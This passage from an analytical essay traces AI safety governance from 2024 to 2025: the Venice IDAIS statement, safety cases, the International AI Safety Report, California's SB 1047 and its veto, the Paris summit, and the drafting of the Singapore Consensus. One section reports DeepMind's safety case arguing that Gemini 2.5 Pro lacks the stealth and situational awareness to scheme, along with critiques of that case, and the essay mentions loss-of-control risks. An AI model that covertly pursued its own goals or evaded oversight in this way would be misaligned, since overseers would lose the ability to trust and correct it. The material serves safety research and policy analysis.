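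This makes research and regulation partial substitutes, because the more the research achieves, the less drastic the rules have to be. A scientist who believed that could spend most of a year on a research agenda without changing their mind about regulation, so a 2025 agenda is weak evidence that the scientists behind it had given up on binding rules.

### Venice

The third IDAIS dialogue met in Venice in early September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' press release, describes the meeting's focus as enforcement mechanisms for the red lines from Beijing. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories, eight of whom had co-written the *Science* paper. The signatories also included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, so at least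 two people from companies that would have to write safety cases signed the demand.

The first of the IDAIS signatories' three proposals was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. National safety authorities would meet in a new international body, which would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs, fixed in advance, that trigger an agreed response). Experts and authorities would add incident reporting and contingency plans. The signatories wanted all of this regardless of when advanced AI might arrive.

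The second proposal, a Safety Assurance Framework, starts from the Beijing red lines and adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. For example, if the red line is a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, the threshold might be the ability to complete several of the necessary steps. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case". States "could require that independent experts approve" it before further training or deployment.

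Like the demand from Ditchley Park, this requirement would in effect be a licence, though independent experts might give the approval instead of a regulator. It goes beyond the *Science* paper, where licensing was for exceptionally capable systems at some later date. The requirement could apply much sooner because an early-warning threshold is set below the red line.

The signatories also wanted automatic checks, after a model's release, that the assumptions behind its safety case still held, and a safe shutdown if someone ran the model in an environment the case did not cover. For sufficiently advanced systems, developers would have to describe their organisation in the safety case, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Engineers would have an individual duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do.

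The Venice statement was stricter than the Beijing one in most respects, because the signatories now explained how a developer would have to prove compliance with the red lines. But they worded some of the toughest parts cautiously, which made the demands somewhat easier for a government to accept in part. They wrote that states *should* mandate regular testing and independent audits, and that states *could* require expert approval. The Beijing statement had made each country's access to global markets depend on an audit of its rules, whereas the Venice statement gave restricting market access as one example of a penalty that states might use, under standards that the new body could set over time.

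### Verification, money and the "carve out"

The third proposal was research on verification, meaning techniques that let a state check a developer's safety claims and, eventually, those of another state. A government might want to confirm that a foreign company ran the tests in its safety case, but the company will not hand over its model to prove it. The signatories therefore wanted methods that establish facts without revealing secrets. They listed independent audits, audit trails in software, and hardware-enabled mechanisms (functions in a chip that can report or restrict what runs on it). They noted that trusted verification methods had previously made specific international agreements possible despite wider political tensions.

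To pay for this work, they proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Until then the figure had always been a third. Just after the meeting, Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema and co-founder of the institute that hosted it, published the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In that version, the target is still a third.

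Gardels probably had an earlier draft, in which case the signatories loosened their demand for money late by dropping the number. The two versions also define a safety case differently. In Gardels's version, a developer demonstrates a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". In the IDAIS statement, the developer must supply a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. If Gardels's version did come first, the signatories also made the standard of proof stricter.

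The Venice demand for money is looser than the earlier one, but a company could not meet it by relabelling its product work, because the funds would support independent research. The money would come from governments and philanthropists as well as companies.

The signatories also asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This is very close to what happened in Singapore eight months later. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Venice, as did Ong Chen Hui. So these scientists already wanted to protect technical cooperation from political rivalry in September 2024, when they were still asking for mandatory safety cases in the same document. They saw the two as connected, because research on verification would help states enforce the rules. The Singapore text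 kept safety cases as a research topic but dropped the duty to submit one.

### Can anyone write a convincing safety case?

The main objection to mandatory safety cases was that nobody knew how to write a convincing one for a highly capable system. An aircraft manufacturer has decades of accident records and well-understood physics to draw on, while an AI developer has a model whose workings it can't explain and tests that may miss important problems. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that the necessary science did not exist yet and that testing gives only a coarse-grained understanding of a model. If a safety case must be quantitative and convincing, and no one can produce one, requiring it amounts to banning every system above the threshold.

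The reply was, in effect, that the requirement should stop developers from building a powerful system until they can show it is safe. Russell said in the University of Oxford announcement that increasing the capabilities of AI before anyone understands how to make it safe is "utterly reckless", and called it ridiculous for companies to complain that rules are too hard to satisfy. The duty should be manageable for weaker systems, because developers can argue that these systems aren't capable of causing serious harm.

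The reply is consistent, but the ban's effect depends heavily on where governments set the threshold. A threshold just below catastrophe would affect a handful of systems that most people would be glad to delay, while a lower one, set to allow for poor tests, would also stop useful models that pose little danger. The scientists had asked for large safety margins, which push the threshold down, and no government had worked out what would be lost as a result.

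Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This concern has some merit, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but they agree that AI companies could end up with "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

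Developers have since tried to write real safety cases. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the danger that the model might secretly pursue its own goals. It was an argument from inability. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm in this way. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have enough of both.

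Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised its clear structure and unusually open discussion of its weak points. They also found serious problems. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They doubted that severe harm requires great stealth, since people have caused it by accident under ordinary supervision. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes.

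The reviewers also pointed out that developers want some of these abilities, including situational awareness, because they make a product more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to build abilities that its safety case relied on the model lacking, and the argument would stop holding as that work succeeded. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether DeepMind had meant it only as research. Under the 2024 proposals, release would have depended on a safety case.

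Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think that AI safety cases also start too late, because most of them justify a finished system at deployment. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful choices throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. This criticism applies more to what companies and researchers later did with the idea than to the original demands. The *Science* paper called for auditors to be present from the start of development, and the Venice signatories wanted approval to be required before further training.

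OpenAI moved in that direction in September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the document requires someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and it lets each senior leader who reviews the case veto the training run.

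These reviewers are internal, however. The head of research at a company can veto a training run, but also has good reasons to want it to go ahead. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument, but leave the decision to the company's leaders. The scientists in Venice had wanted independent experts to approve the safety case.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn of a problem that the 2024 texts had not anticipated. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood their system, but if an AI writes it under time pressure, it may look coherent while nobody at the company understands the system well enough to make safety decisions about it. They want decision-makers to demonstrate that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They also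 found that frontier developers do not give safety cases to their customers, so a manufacturer who wants to use a model in a dangerous setting has to argue for its safety without the developer's evidence.

OpenAI, which would be subject to a legal duty, is now among those pressing for one. In a 2026 policy statement, it asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", which sounds much like the triggers in the *Science* paper. At the end of November it proposed requiring labs to show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability levels. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a news briefing, noted that the company had not specified who would verify this.

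## Setbacks for regulation and a scientific report without policy advice, May 2024 to April 2025

On 17 May 2024 the UK government published the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which contains no policy advice. On 20 May *Science* published the paper he led, which demands safety cases and readiness to license. Governments received the interim report at the Seoul summit on 22 May, according to Bengio's account in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

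Six of Bengio's co-authors on the *Science* paper later worked on the full edition, and all of them except Hinton were already listed as contributors to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Bengio and these five scientists therefore demanded binding rules in one text and declined to recommend any in another in the same week.

Over the next year, Bengio's group turned the interim report into a full one, while politicians in California, Washington and Brussels rejected or dropped several measures similar to those the scientists had asked for.

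### A report that stops short of advice

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver the report that 30 nations had agreed on there, supported by a secretariat at its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's notice on the full edition. Bengio modeled the report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also reviews evidence without telling governments which policies to adopt. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the scientists writing the AI report had full control of their text. Bengio wrote in the foreword that this independence had been important to him.

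*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, dates the report's full edition to 29 January 2025. In the report, Bengio and the other writers asked what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. They left policymakers to decide how much caution is appropriate when a risk is uncertain.

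Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor, or the governments that supported it. The disclaimer let Bengio run the project while campaigning for laws in his own name, and made it easier for governments with very different laws to take part. The panel for the interim edition, which would probably never have agreed on a licensing law, included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Denise Wong of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which later helped write the Singapore Consensus.

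The rule against recommendations still let the writers report much evidence that supported the scientists' demands. They found that companies share little about their systems, especially before release, which makes it hard for outsiders to help manage the risks. They described most existing tests as "spot checks" that often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Evaluators often need more time and more direct access to models and training data than companies typically give them. These findings support registration and a right of access for auditors, which several of the same people had called for in *Science*.

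However, the report leaves out some of the evidence a legislator would need. It does not discuss how different kinds of regulation might affect the speed of AI development and adoption, and it excludes the benefits of AI from its scope. Opponents of regulation mostly argue that it slows innovation and sacrifices those benefits, so a legislator could learn a lot from the report about the dangers of AI but very little about the drawbacks of regulating it.

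The experts also disagreed about the dangers. Some thought the more speculative risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years. They were also divided on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Some considered it implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time was not capable of it.

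It was easier to agree on what they did not know. The writers found a broad consensus among researchers that progress on six questions would help:

- How fast will capabilities advance, and how can anyone measure this reliably?
- Which risk thresholds should trigger mitigations?
- How can policymakers get the information about AI that matters for public safety?
- How can companies, researchers and governments reliably assess the risks of developing and releasing a system?
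- How do these models work internally?
- How can developers design them to behave reliably?

This is a small research agenda, three months before the meeting in Singapore. Some of the governance demands reappear in it as research problems. For instance, the *Science* paper called for governments to set thresholds by law, while here researchers are meant to work them out.

### The evidence dilemma

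The writers called a problem that recurs throughout the report the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so policymakers often have to decide without much evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a risk may arrive before anyone has prepared for it, when it may be too late to reduce.

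The writers' example was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI tools becoming good enough. If a school had waited for a careful study before changing its exams, cheating would already have been widespread there by the time the study came out, though schools can at least recover from that harm.

Their own report soon provided another example. It covered evidence published before 5 December 2024, and between that date and the report's publication, OpenAI shared early test results for its model o3. The model did much better than earlier ones on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. On a test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a breakthrough that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front of the report asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities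 since the experts assessed the risks. He could not say how much the risks had changed, because nobody outside OpenAI knew yet what o3 could do in practice.

According to the writers, companies and governments were already developing two kinds of measure that might ease the dilemma. One triggers a specific mitigation when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. These are essentially the if-then rules and safety cases of the *Science* paper. In that paper, Bengio and his co-authors had called on governments to make both compulsory, but he and the other writers now described them as existing practice and said only that they "may reduce" the problem.

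A trigger works badly if the tests miss hazards, which the report said they often do. With a safety case, missing evidence counts against release. Legislators who took the report's criticism of testing seriously would therefore have some reason to prefer safety cases, though the report did not recommend them.

For the worst risks, acting too late is a worse mistake than acting too early, because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule but nobody can undo a pandemic. The word "dilemma" can also obscure this difference. Still, repeal is harder in practice than in theory, and Bengio and colleagues, who kept the dilemma in the 2026 edition, warned that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. The argument from severity could also justify almost any precaution against a terrible enough danger, however improbable, so policymakers still need some idea of how probable the danger is,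 which the experts could not give them for loss of control.

### SB 1047, the "bare minimum"

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. In June, a researcher at the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system would qualify. Like the scientists' demand that governments be ready to license models, the bill was meant for future systems.

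The bill would have required developers to test such models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or seriously damaging critical infrastructure, and to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It still fell well short of what the scientists had asked for elsewhere.

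| What the scientists had asked for | What SB 1047 contained |
|---|---|
| Proof of safety to a regulator before release (Ditchley Park), or approval by independent experts (Venice) | No need for permission to train or release a model |
| A safety case that government experts and outside auditors examine (*Science* paper) | The company assesses its own risks and files a safety plan |
| Liability for harm that a developer could have foreseen and prevented | Liability for harm or imminent threats from models the developer directly controls, but no strict liability |
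| Ability to shut down all copies of a dangerous system (Ditchley Park) | Ability to shut down the copies under the developer's control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The same |

On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and listed what it lacked, starting with a licensing regime. Three of the four had signed the *Science* paper that spring, and they were evidently willing to campaign for much less than they had asked for there if it had a chance of becoming law.

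The letter was partly an answer to claims that the bill would drive start-ups out of California. The professors replied that few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, and that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. The second point is strong, since a company could not escape the law by moving its headquarters to Texas. The first leaves out an indirect effect on start-ups the law would not cover. Many of them build their products on open models that large companies give away, and they would suffer if the law made those companies more reluctant to release models.

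The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was among the opponents, and critics worried particularly about open-source development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters thought amendments made between February and August had largely resolved this concern. The amended bill did not require developers to shut down copies of a model that had left their control, and it limited their liability when other people heavily modified a model.

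Bengio replied to Li on 15 August in an article for Fortune, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which Wiener's office helped arrange. He wrote that open source is not good in all circumstances, because nobody can take a model back after release. He mentioned an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use.

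He also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", a strange argument for a bill that relied on companies to assess themselves. He seems to have meant that these assessments would have legal consequences. Large developers had already promised many of the same measures voluntarily, and he wanted to move "from voluntary to legal commitments" so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. At the time, he was also in charge of the full edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose authors were still gathering evidence.

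Hinton supported the bill in similar terms, saying he wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In September he also signed a statement by AI company employees that called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

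OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier models were a matter for federal law. In a post included in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a round-up of the debate on LessWrong, Tegmark asked the company to list the "specific rules and standards" it would accept as legally binding if its competitors were bound too. Bengio also said he would prefer a federal law but thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass one. Anthropic's position was closer to the scientists'. After the bill was amended, the company told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

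### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a few weeks after the Venice dialogue. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to how the bill selected the models to regulate. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so.

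That is a reasonable criticism of a threshold based on cost and computing power, and the *Science* paper had also proposed that strict rules depend on capabilities. But it is an odd reason for a veto, which left large models unregulated as well as the small ones SB 1047 would not have covered. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

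Newsom disagreed more deeply with the scientists about which criteria a law should use. He wanted regulation to depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he disliked strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large model. That approach suits a program that screens job applicants better than a model that could help someone make a weapon. The developer of such a model may not know who will use it or for what, and a large model that performs basic functions for one customer can do something dangerous for another.

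He also said that any law must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and follow from an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Newsom faced the evidence dilemma in this decision. He rejected both waiting for a catastrophe and acting on the evidence available in 2024, and he did not say how much more evidence would be enough.

The vetoed bill would have created a first legal duty for American frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and answer for their safety plans. Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre called the veto "incredibly disappointing" in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) and asked for legislation at state, federal and global levels. Newsom asked Li and other researchers to help develop a new approach, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their work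 contributed to a later bill, SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed in September 2025 and Newsom signed at the end of that month.

### The end of the US reporting rule

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, in the same week as the Ditchley Park statement and the Bletchley summit. The order required developers who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to tell the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. This was the closest thing the United States had to the registration that the scientists wanted.

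Biden's order was also fragile. Fortune (2024) pointed out in August that his successor could easily undo it because Congress had never passed it as a law. In their letter on SB 1047, the four professors had called the order a good start but warned that there was a limit to what governments could achieve without new legislation.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that the new administration saw its predecessor's safety initiatives as obstacles to American innovation. Companies could still tell the government about their largest models, but the order no longer required them to. On 29 January, Mila launched the full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and his colleagues described the gap between what companies and governments know about the companies' systems.

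### Paris

The third AI summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full edition of the International AI Safety Report was timed for the summit, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the report was discussed in a back room. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out, and President Macron promoted France's plentiful electricity to data centre builders. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI described "very different energy" from the earlier summits.

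At Seoul, companies had promised to set concrete risk thresholds and test their models' capabilities, a voluntary version of the if-then commitments in the October 2023 paper. Paris was the natural place to check their progress, but the final statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, says of these promises only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The signatories' priorities include jobs, energy use, access to AI for poorer countries, and making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". They wrote that AI's benefits depend on advancing trust and safety, but they set no red lines, thresholds or duties for developers.

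The Canadian text lists 60 signatories, including China, Singapore and the European Union, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61. The United States and Britain refused to sign. They had very different reasons, though news reports often presented this as a joint rejection. Britain cited national security concerns. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that the Americans gave no specific reason, though Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack "excessive regulation".

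Some of the people most worried about AI risk wanted countries to refuse too. CSIS notes that the Future of Life Institute had urged them not to sign. Before the summit, Tegmark had called it "a big fork in the road" and said France could lead the rest of the world, according to The News' *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. Afterwards he told Davies that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards for international and technical collaboration, and that this was why countries had not signed. That may explain Britain's refusal, but it is a poor explanation of the American one, because a government that objected to excessive regulation is unlikely to have wanted a stronger text.

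Bengio complained that governments had ignored the evidence. He wrote on X that science showed major risks on a time scale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". He did not name a policy they should have adopted. The post was much less specific than his article on SB 1047, but it was about as far as he could go while speaking on the basis of the report he had just delivered.

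Russell was in Paris for scientific talks the week before. In an AFP interview published in The Standard, he said that AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm to humans. He had made essentially the same demand since Ditchley Park, that developers show their systems are safe before anyone uses them. The Paris statement fell far short of that demand.

Others were pleased with the change. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, titled his article *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). The declarations and promises made at Bletchley and Seoul were not binding, so the Paris summit removed no legal duty. It did remove a chance for governments to ask companies publicly whether they had kept their promises, and that sort of pressure is the main way to enforce voluntary commitments.

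### London and Brussels

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The scientists had wanted governments to have their own experts who could test advanced models, and the institute was one of the few bodies that tested them.

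The new name probably did little harm to that demand. The October 2023 paper had asked regulators to check for the sort of dangerous capability that the institute kept on its list. The change was a bigger loss for people who worry mainly about discrimination. The institute continued to support Bengio's work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October 2025 update, lists it in the secretariat under its new name.

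On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. Victims often cannot show how a developer's mistake led to the harm, because the evidence is inside a system that only the developer can examine. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the developer's fault had caused the harm.

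The loss of the directive mattered because the liability that Bengio and his co-authors had asked for does little for a victim who can't prove what happened. But the EU's retreat was narrower than Washington's. The EU had already updated its general rules on defective products to cover software, and it kept the AI Act, in force since August 2024, which would require developers to notify the Commission of their largest general-purpose models from August 2025. Europe was therefore about to introduce a kind of registration just as the United States abandoned it. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported, however, that Europe seemed to be reconsidering strict rules.

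### Another California bill

By 9 May 2025, the day after the Singapore Consensus came out, Bengio, Hinton and Russell were again supporting legislation in California. They and Gillian Hadfield had signed an *Open letter the merits of SB 813*, backing a bill under which private bodies authorised by the state would certify that AI systems met safety standards. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. The signatories called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". The bill required less of developers than SB 1047, which would have made safety testing compulsory, and far less than the safety cases they had demanded a year earlier.

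## How the Singapore Consensus was drafted and why it left policy out, April to May 2025

Singapore's one-day conference on AI safety research took place on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit. The organisers may have chosen the date more for convenience than for political reasons. A large machine-learning conference had brought some 8,500 participants to the city that week (Teo, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, 2025), so many of the researchers the organisers wanted were probably already there.

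By then the eight members of the planning committee had written a draft, taking its contents from the January 2025 International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources of research priorities, including documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and government bodies in Britain and the United States. The committee sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds in response to their written and in-person comments. The final text came out twelve days after the meeting.

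The participants were commenting on an existing draft, so the committee had probably chosen the subject before most of them saw anything. Song and colleagues don't mention a policy chapter being cut or an argument about whether to have one. Disagreement among the participants is therefore an unlikely reason for leaving policy out, though the committee may have left it out because it expected disagreement.

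The word "consensus" may also suggest more agreement than the process established. Song and colleagues describe rounds of feedback but no vote, and they list the participants as contributors in their individual capacities. Being listed therefore commits a person to less than signing an IDAIS statement does. Researchers also used the same terms in incompatible ways, so the writers added a table of definitions, without claiming that theirs were better than anyone else's.

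### Who took part

*SCAI 2025*, the Singapore Conference on AI's page for the event, names the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as the organiser, with support from Teo's ministry. Two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, helped coordinate the writing, and two of their colleagues contributed. IMDA could therefore influence the wording, but all eight members of the planning committee were academics. That changed in the second edition, when Lee joined the steering committee of Bengio and colleagues.

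The list of individual contributors has just over 100 names. They came from four main groups:

- *Governments and international bodies*: the AI safety institutes of Singapore, Britain, Japan and South Korea, France's equivalent institute, the EU AI Office and the OECD.
- *Companies*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, among others.
- *Chinese universities and research institutes*: Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
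- *Non-profits*: the Future of Life Institute, the Safe AI Forum, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several groups that test models.

AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* (2025) reported that every government AI safety institute took part, including the American and Chinese ones. But the list of contributors includes nobody from the US institute, and the only person on it from an American government office worked for New York City. A federal official may have attended without contributing, but the text shouldn't be treated as something the US government helped write.

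No major Chinese AI company is on the list either, whereas the 2026 edition lists people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. In 2025 the agreement between the United States and China was mostly between Chinese academics and a mix of American academics, non-profits and company staff, which is a narrower achievement than an agreement between rival developers, let alone rival governments.

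Nearly everyone on the planning committee had publicly supported binding rules. Six members had co-written the *Science* paper, and Tegmark had signed the Ditchley Park statement. Only Luke Ong, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University, had done neither. Mindermann, one of the writing coordinators in Singapore, had done the same job for the *Science* paper. So whatever the reason for leaving policy out, people who supported regulation accepted it.

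The wider group was more mixed. It included two employees of OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 the year before, and they might have refused to sign a demand for licensing. But people from Anthropic and Zhipu had signed the Venice demand for mandatory safety cases seven months earlier, so company staff don't always refuse.

### The scope clause

Song and colleagues exclude "AI policy research" in a single clause under the heading "Scope", and they give no reason.

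The clause excludes policy research as well as policy recommendations. It rules out, for example, a study of whether registration helps regulators find dangerous models, or of what licensing costs small companies. Legislators in California had needed this sort of evidence in 2024, and the scientists could have listed such studies as priorities without asking any government to pass a law.

Song and colleagues call technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". They write that the rest depends on choices to build a healthy AI ecosystem, study risks, implement mitigations, and fit the solutions into effective frameworks for managing risk. They don't say who should make these choices or whether anyone should be obliged to, so both someone who wants licensing and a company that wants to regulate itself could agree with the passage.

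The committee drew its priorities from 13 sources, including the *Science* paper. In Singapore, six of that paper's authors used its research agenda but left out its governance demands.

The hosts explained the focus on research more fully than the Singapore Consensus does. Teo told the participants that Singapore had long set high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage, and "this is why research is so critical at this juncture". She wanted the day's work to lead into policy discussions, including a meeting of ministers a month later. On this account, the document left policy out because other people would discuss it later, at separate meetings.

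That is a sensible way to organise the work, but the immaturity of the science isn't by itself a reason to put research first. Bengio and his co-authors had argued nearly the opposite in *Science*. Because nobody could test these systems properly, they wanted developers to bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

Teo also told the participants that they would discuss how to turn safety research "into real, effective policy", so policy may well have come up at the meeting, even though the draft in front of them excluded it.

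The organisers had another reason to avoid contested subjects. According to the conference's page, the Singapore Consensus was meant to "demonstrate substantial consensus" about which technical research areas matter, and public disagreement among contributors over its contents would have defeated that aim. Such disagreement was more likely over licensing, which divided experts, companies and governments, than over better tests, which hardly anyone opposes.

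Singapore had not chosen licensing for itself, either. In her speech, Teo listed governance frameworks, a regional guide, a testing exercise and a pilot scheme to match companies with testers. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, IMDA officials mentioned "other governance areas" besides the research priorities and described working on them through a group of Southeast Asian governments that Singapore chairs. They treated governance as a job for officials, separate from the research, and the group's main products were also guides. As host, Singapore was therefore unlikely to push for registration or mandatory safety cases, although nothing suggests that it stopped the committee from proposing them.

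### Twelve questions in December 2023

Singapore had held an earlier conference of this kind from 4 to 6 December 2023, about a month after the Bletchley summit. That was before SB 1047 was vetoed, Trump revoked the American reporting rule and the Paris summit took place. If the hosts already preferred asking questions to making demands, those later setbacks can't have given rise to the format.

At the 2023 conference, 42 delegates started with 170 questions about AI and cut them to 12 through debate and indicative votes. They wrote a 74-page report in three days, according to *SCAI* (2024), an account by the Topos Institute, which organised the event with the government. For each question, the delegates set out the assumptions behind it, worded it precisely, explained why it mattered, and described what progress on it would look like.

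The organisers chose this format because experts tend to arrive with fixed opinions. Some see AI mainly as an opportunity and others as a threat, and those who worry disagree about which dangers come first. Topos Institute wanted delegates to identify the important issues together and agree on goals before presenting solutions. The delegates included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, and professors from American, British, Chinese and Australian universities. Like the 2025 contributors, they did not have to endorse everything. Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) carries a notice that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of individual participants or the organisers.

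But policy was one of the subjects in 2023. *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists 12 questions. One is what the "optimal governance structures and regulatory measures for AI" would be, and another is where in the AI industry people should ensure equitable access and fair competition. Other questions cover catastrophic risks and methods for evaluating safety, which became the core of the 2025 text. The ministry hoped the questions would steer both policy and research.

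Scientists were publishing problems instead of demands before the setbacks, but policy was excluded only later, when somebody decided between December 2023 and April 2025 that a question about regulation no longer belonged. This timing is consistent with a retreat, since the political mood changed over the same period.

A more ordinary explanation is that the organisers had narrowed a three-day conference on AI in general to a single day on AI safety research, with more than twice as many people. I would expect most broad questions to disappear in such a change, whatever was happening in Washington. The 2023 delegates had also asked how AI could improve education, solve scientific problems and help social causes, and how to combat disinformation campaigns. Most of these subjects were gone from the agenda by 2025 too, and education is unlikely to have been dropped for political reasons.

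### Areas of mutual interest

Song and colleagues offer a theory of why rivals might work together on safety. They draw an analogy with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Safety advances of this kind give the company that develops them little competitive edge, while an accident harms everyone because it may make passengers afraid to fly with any manufacturer's aircraft.

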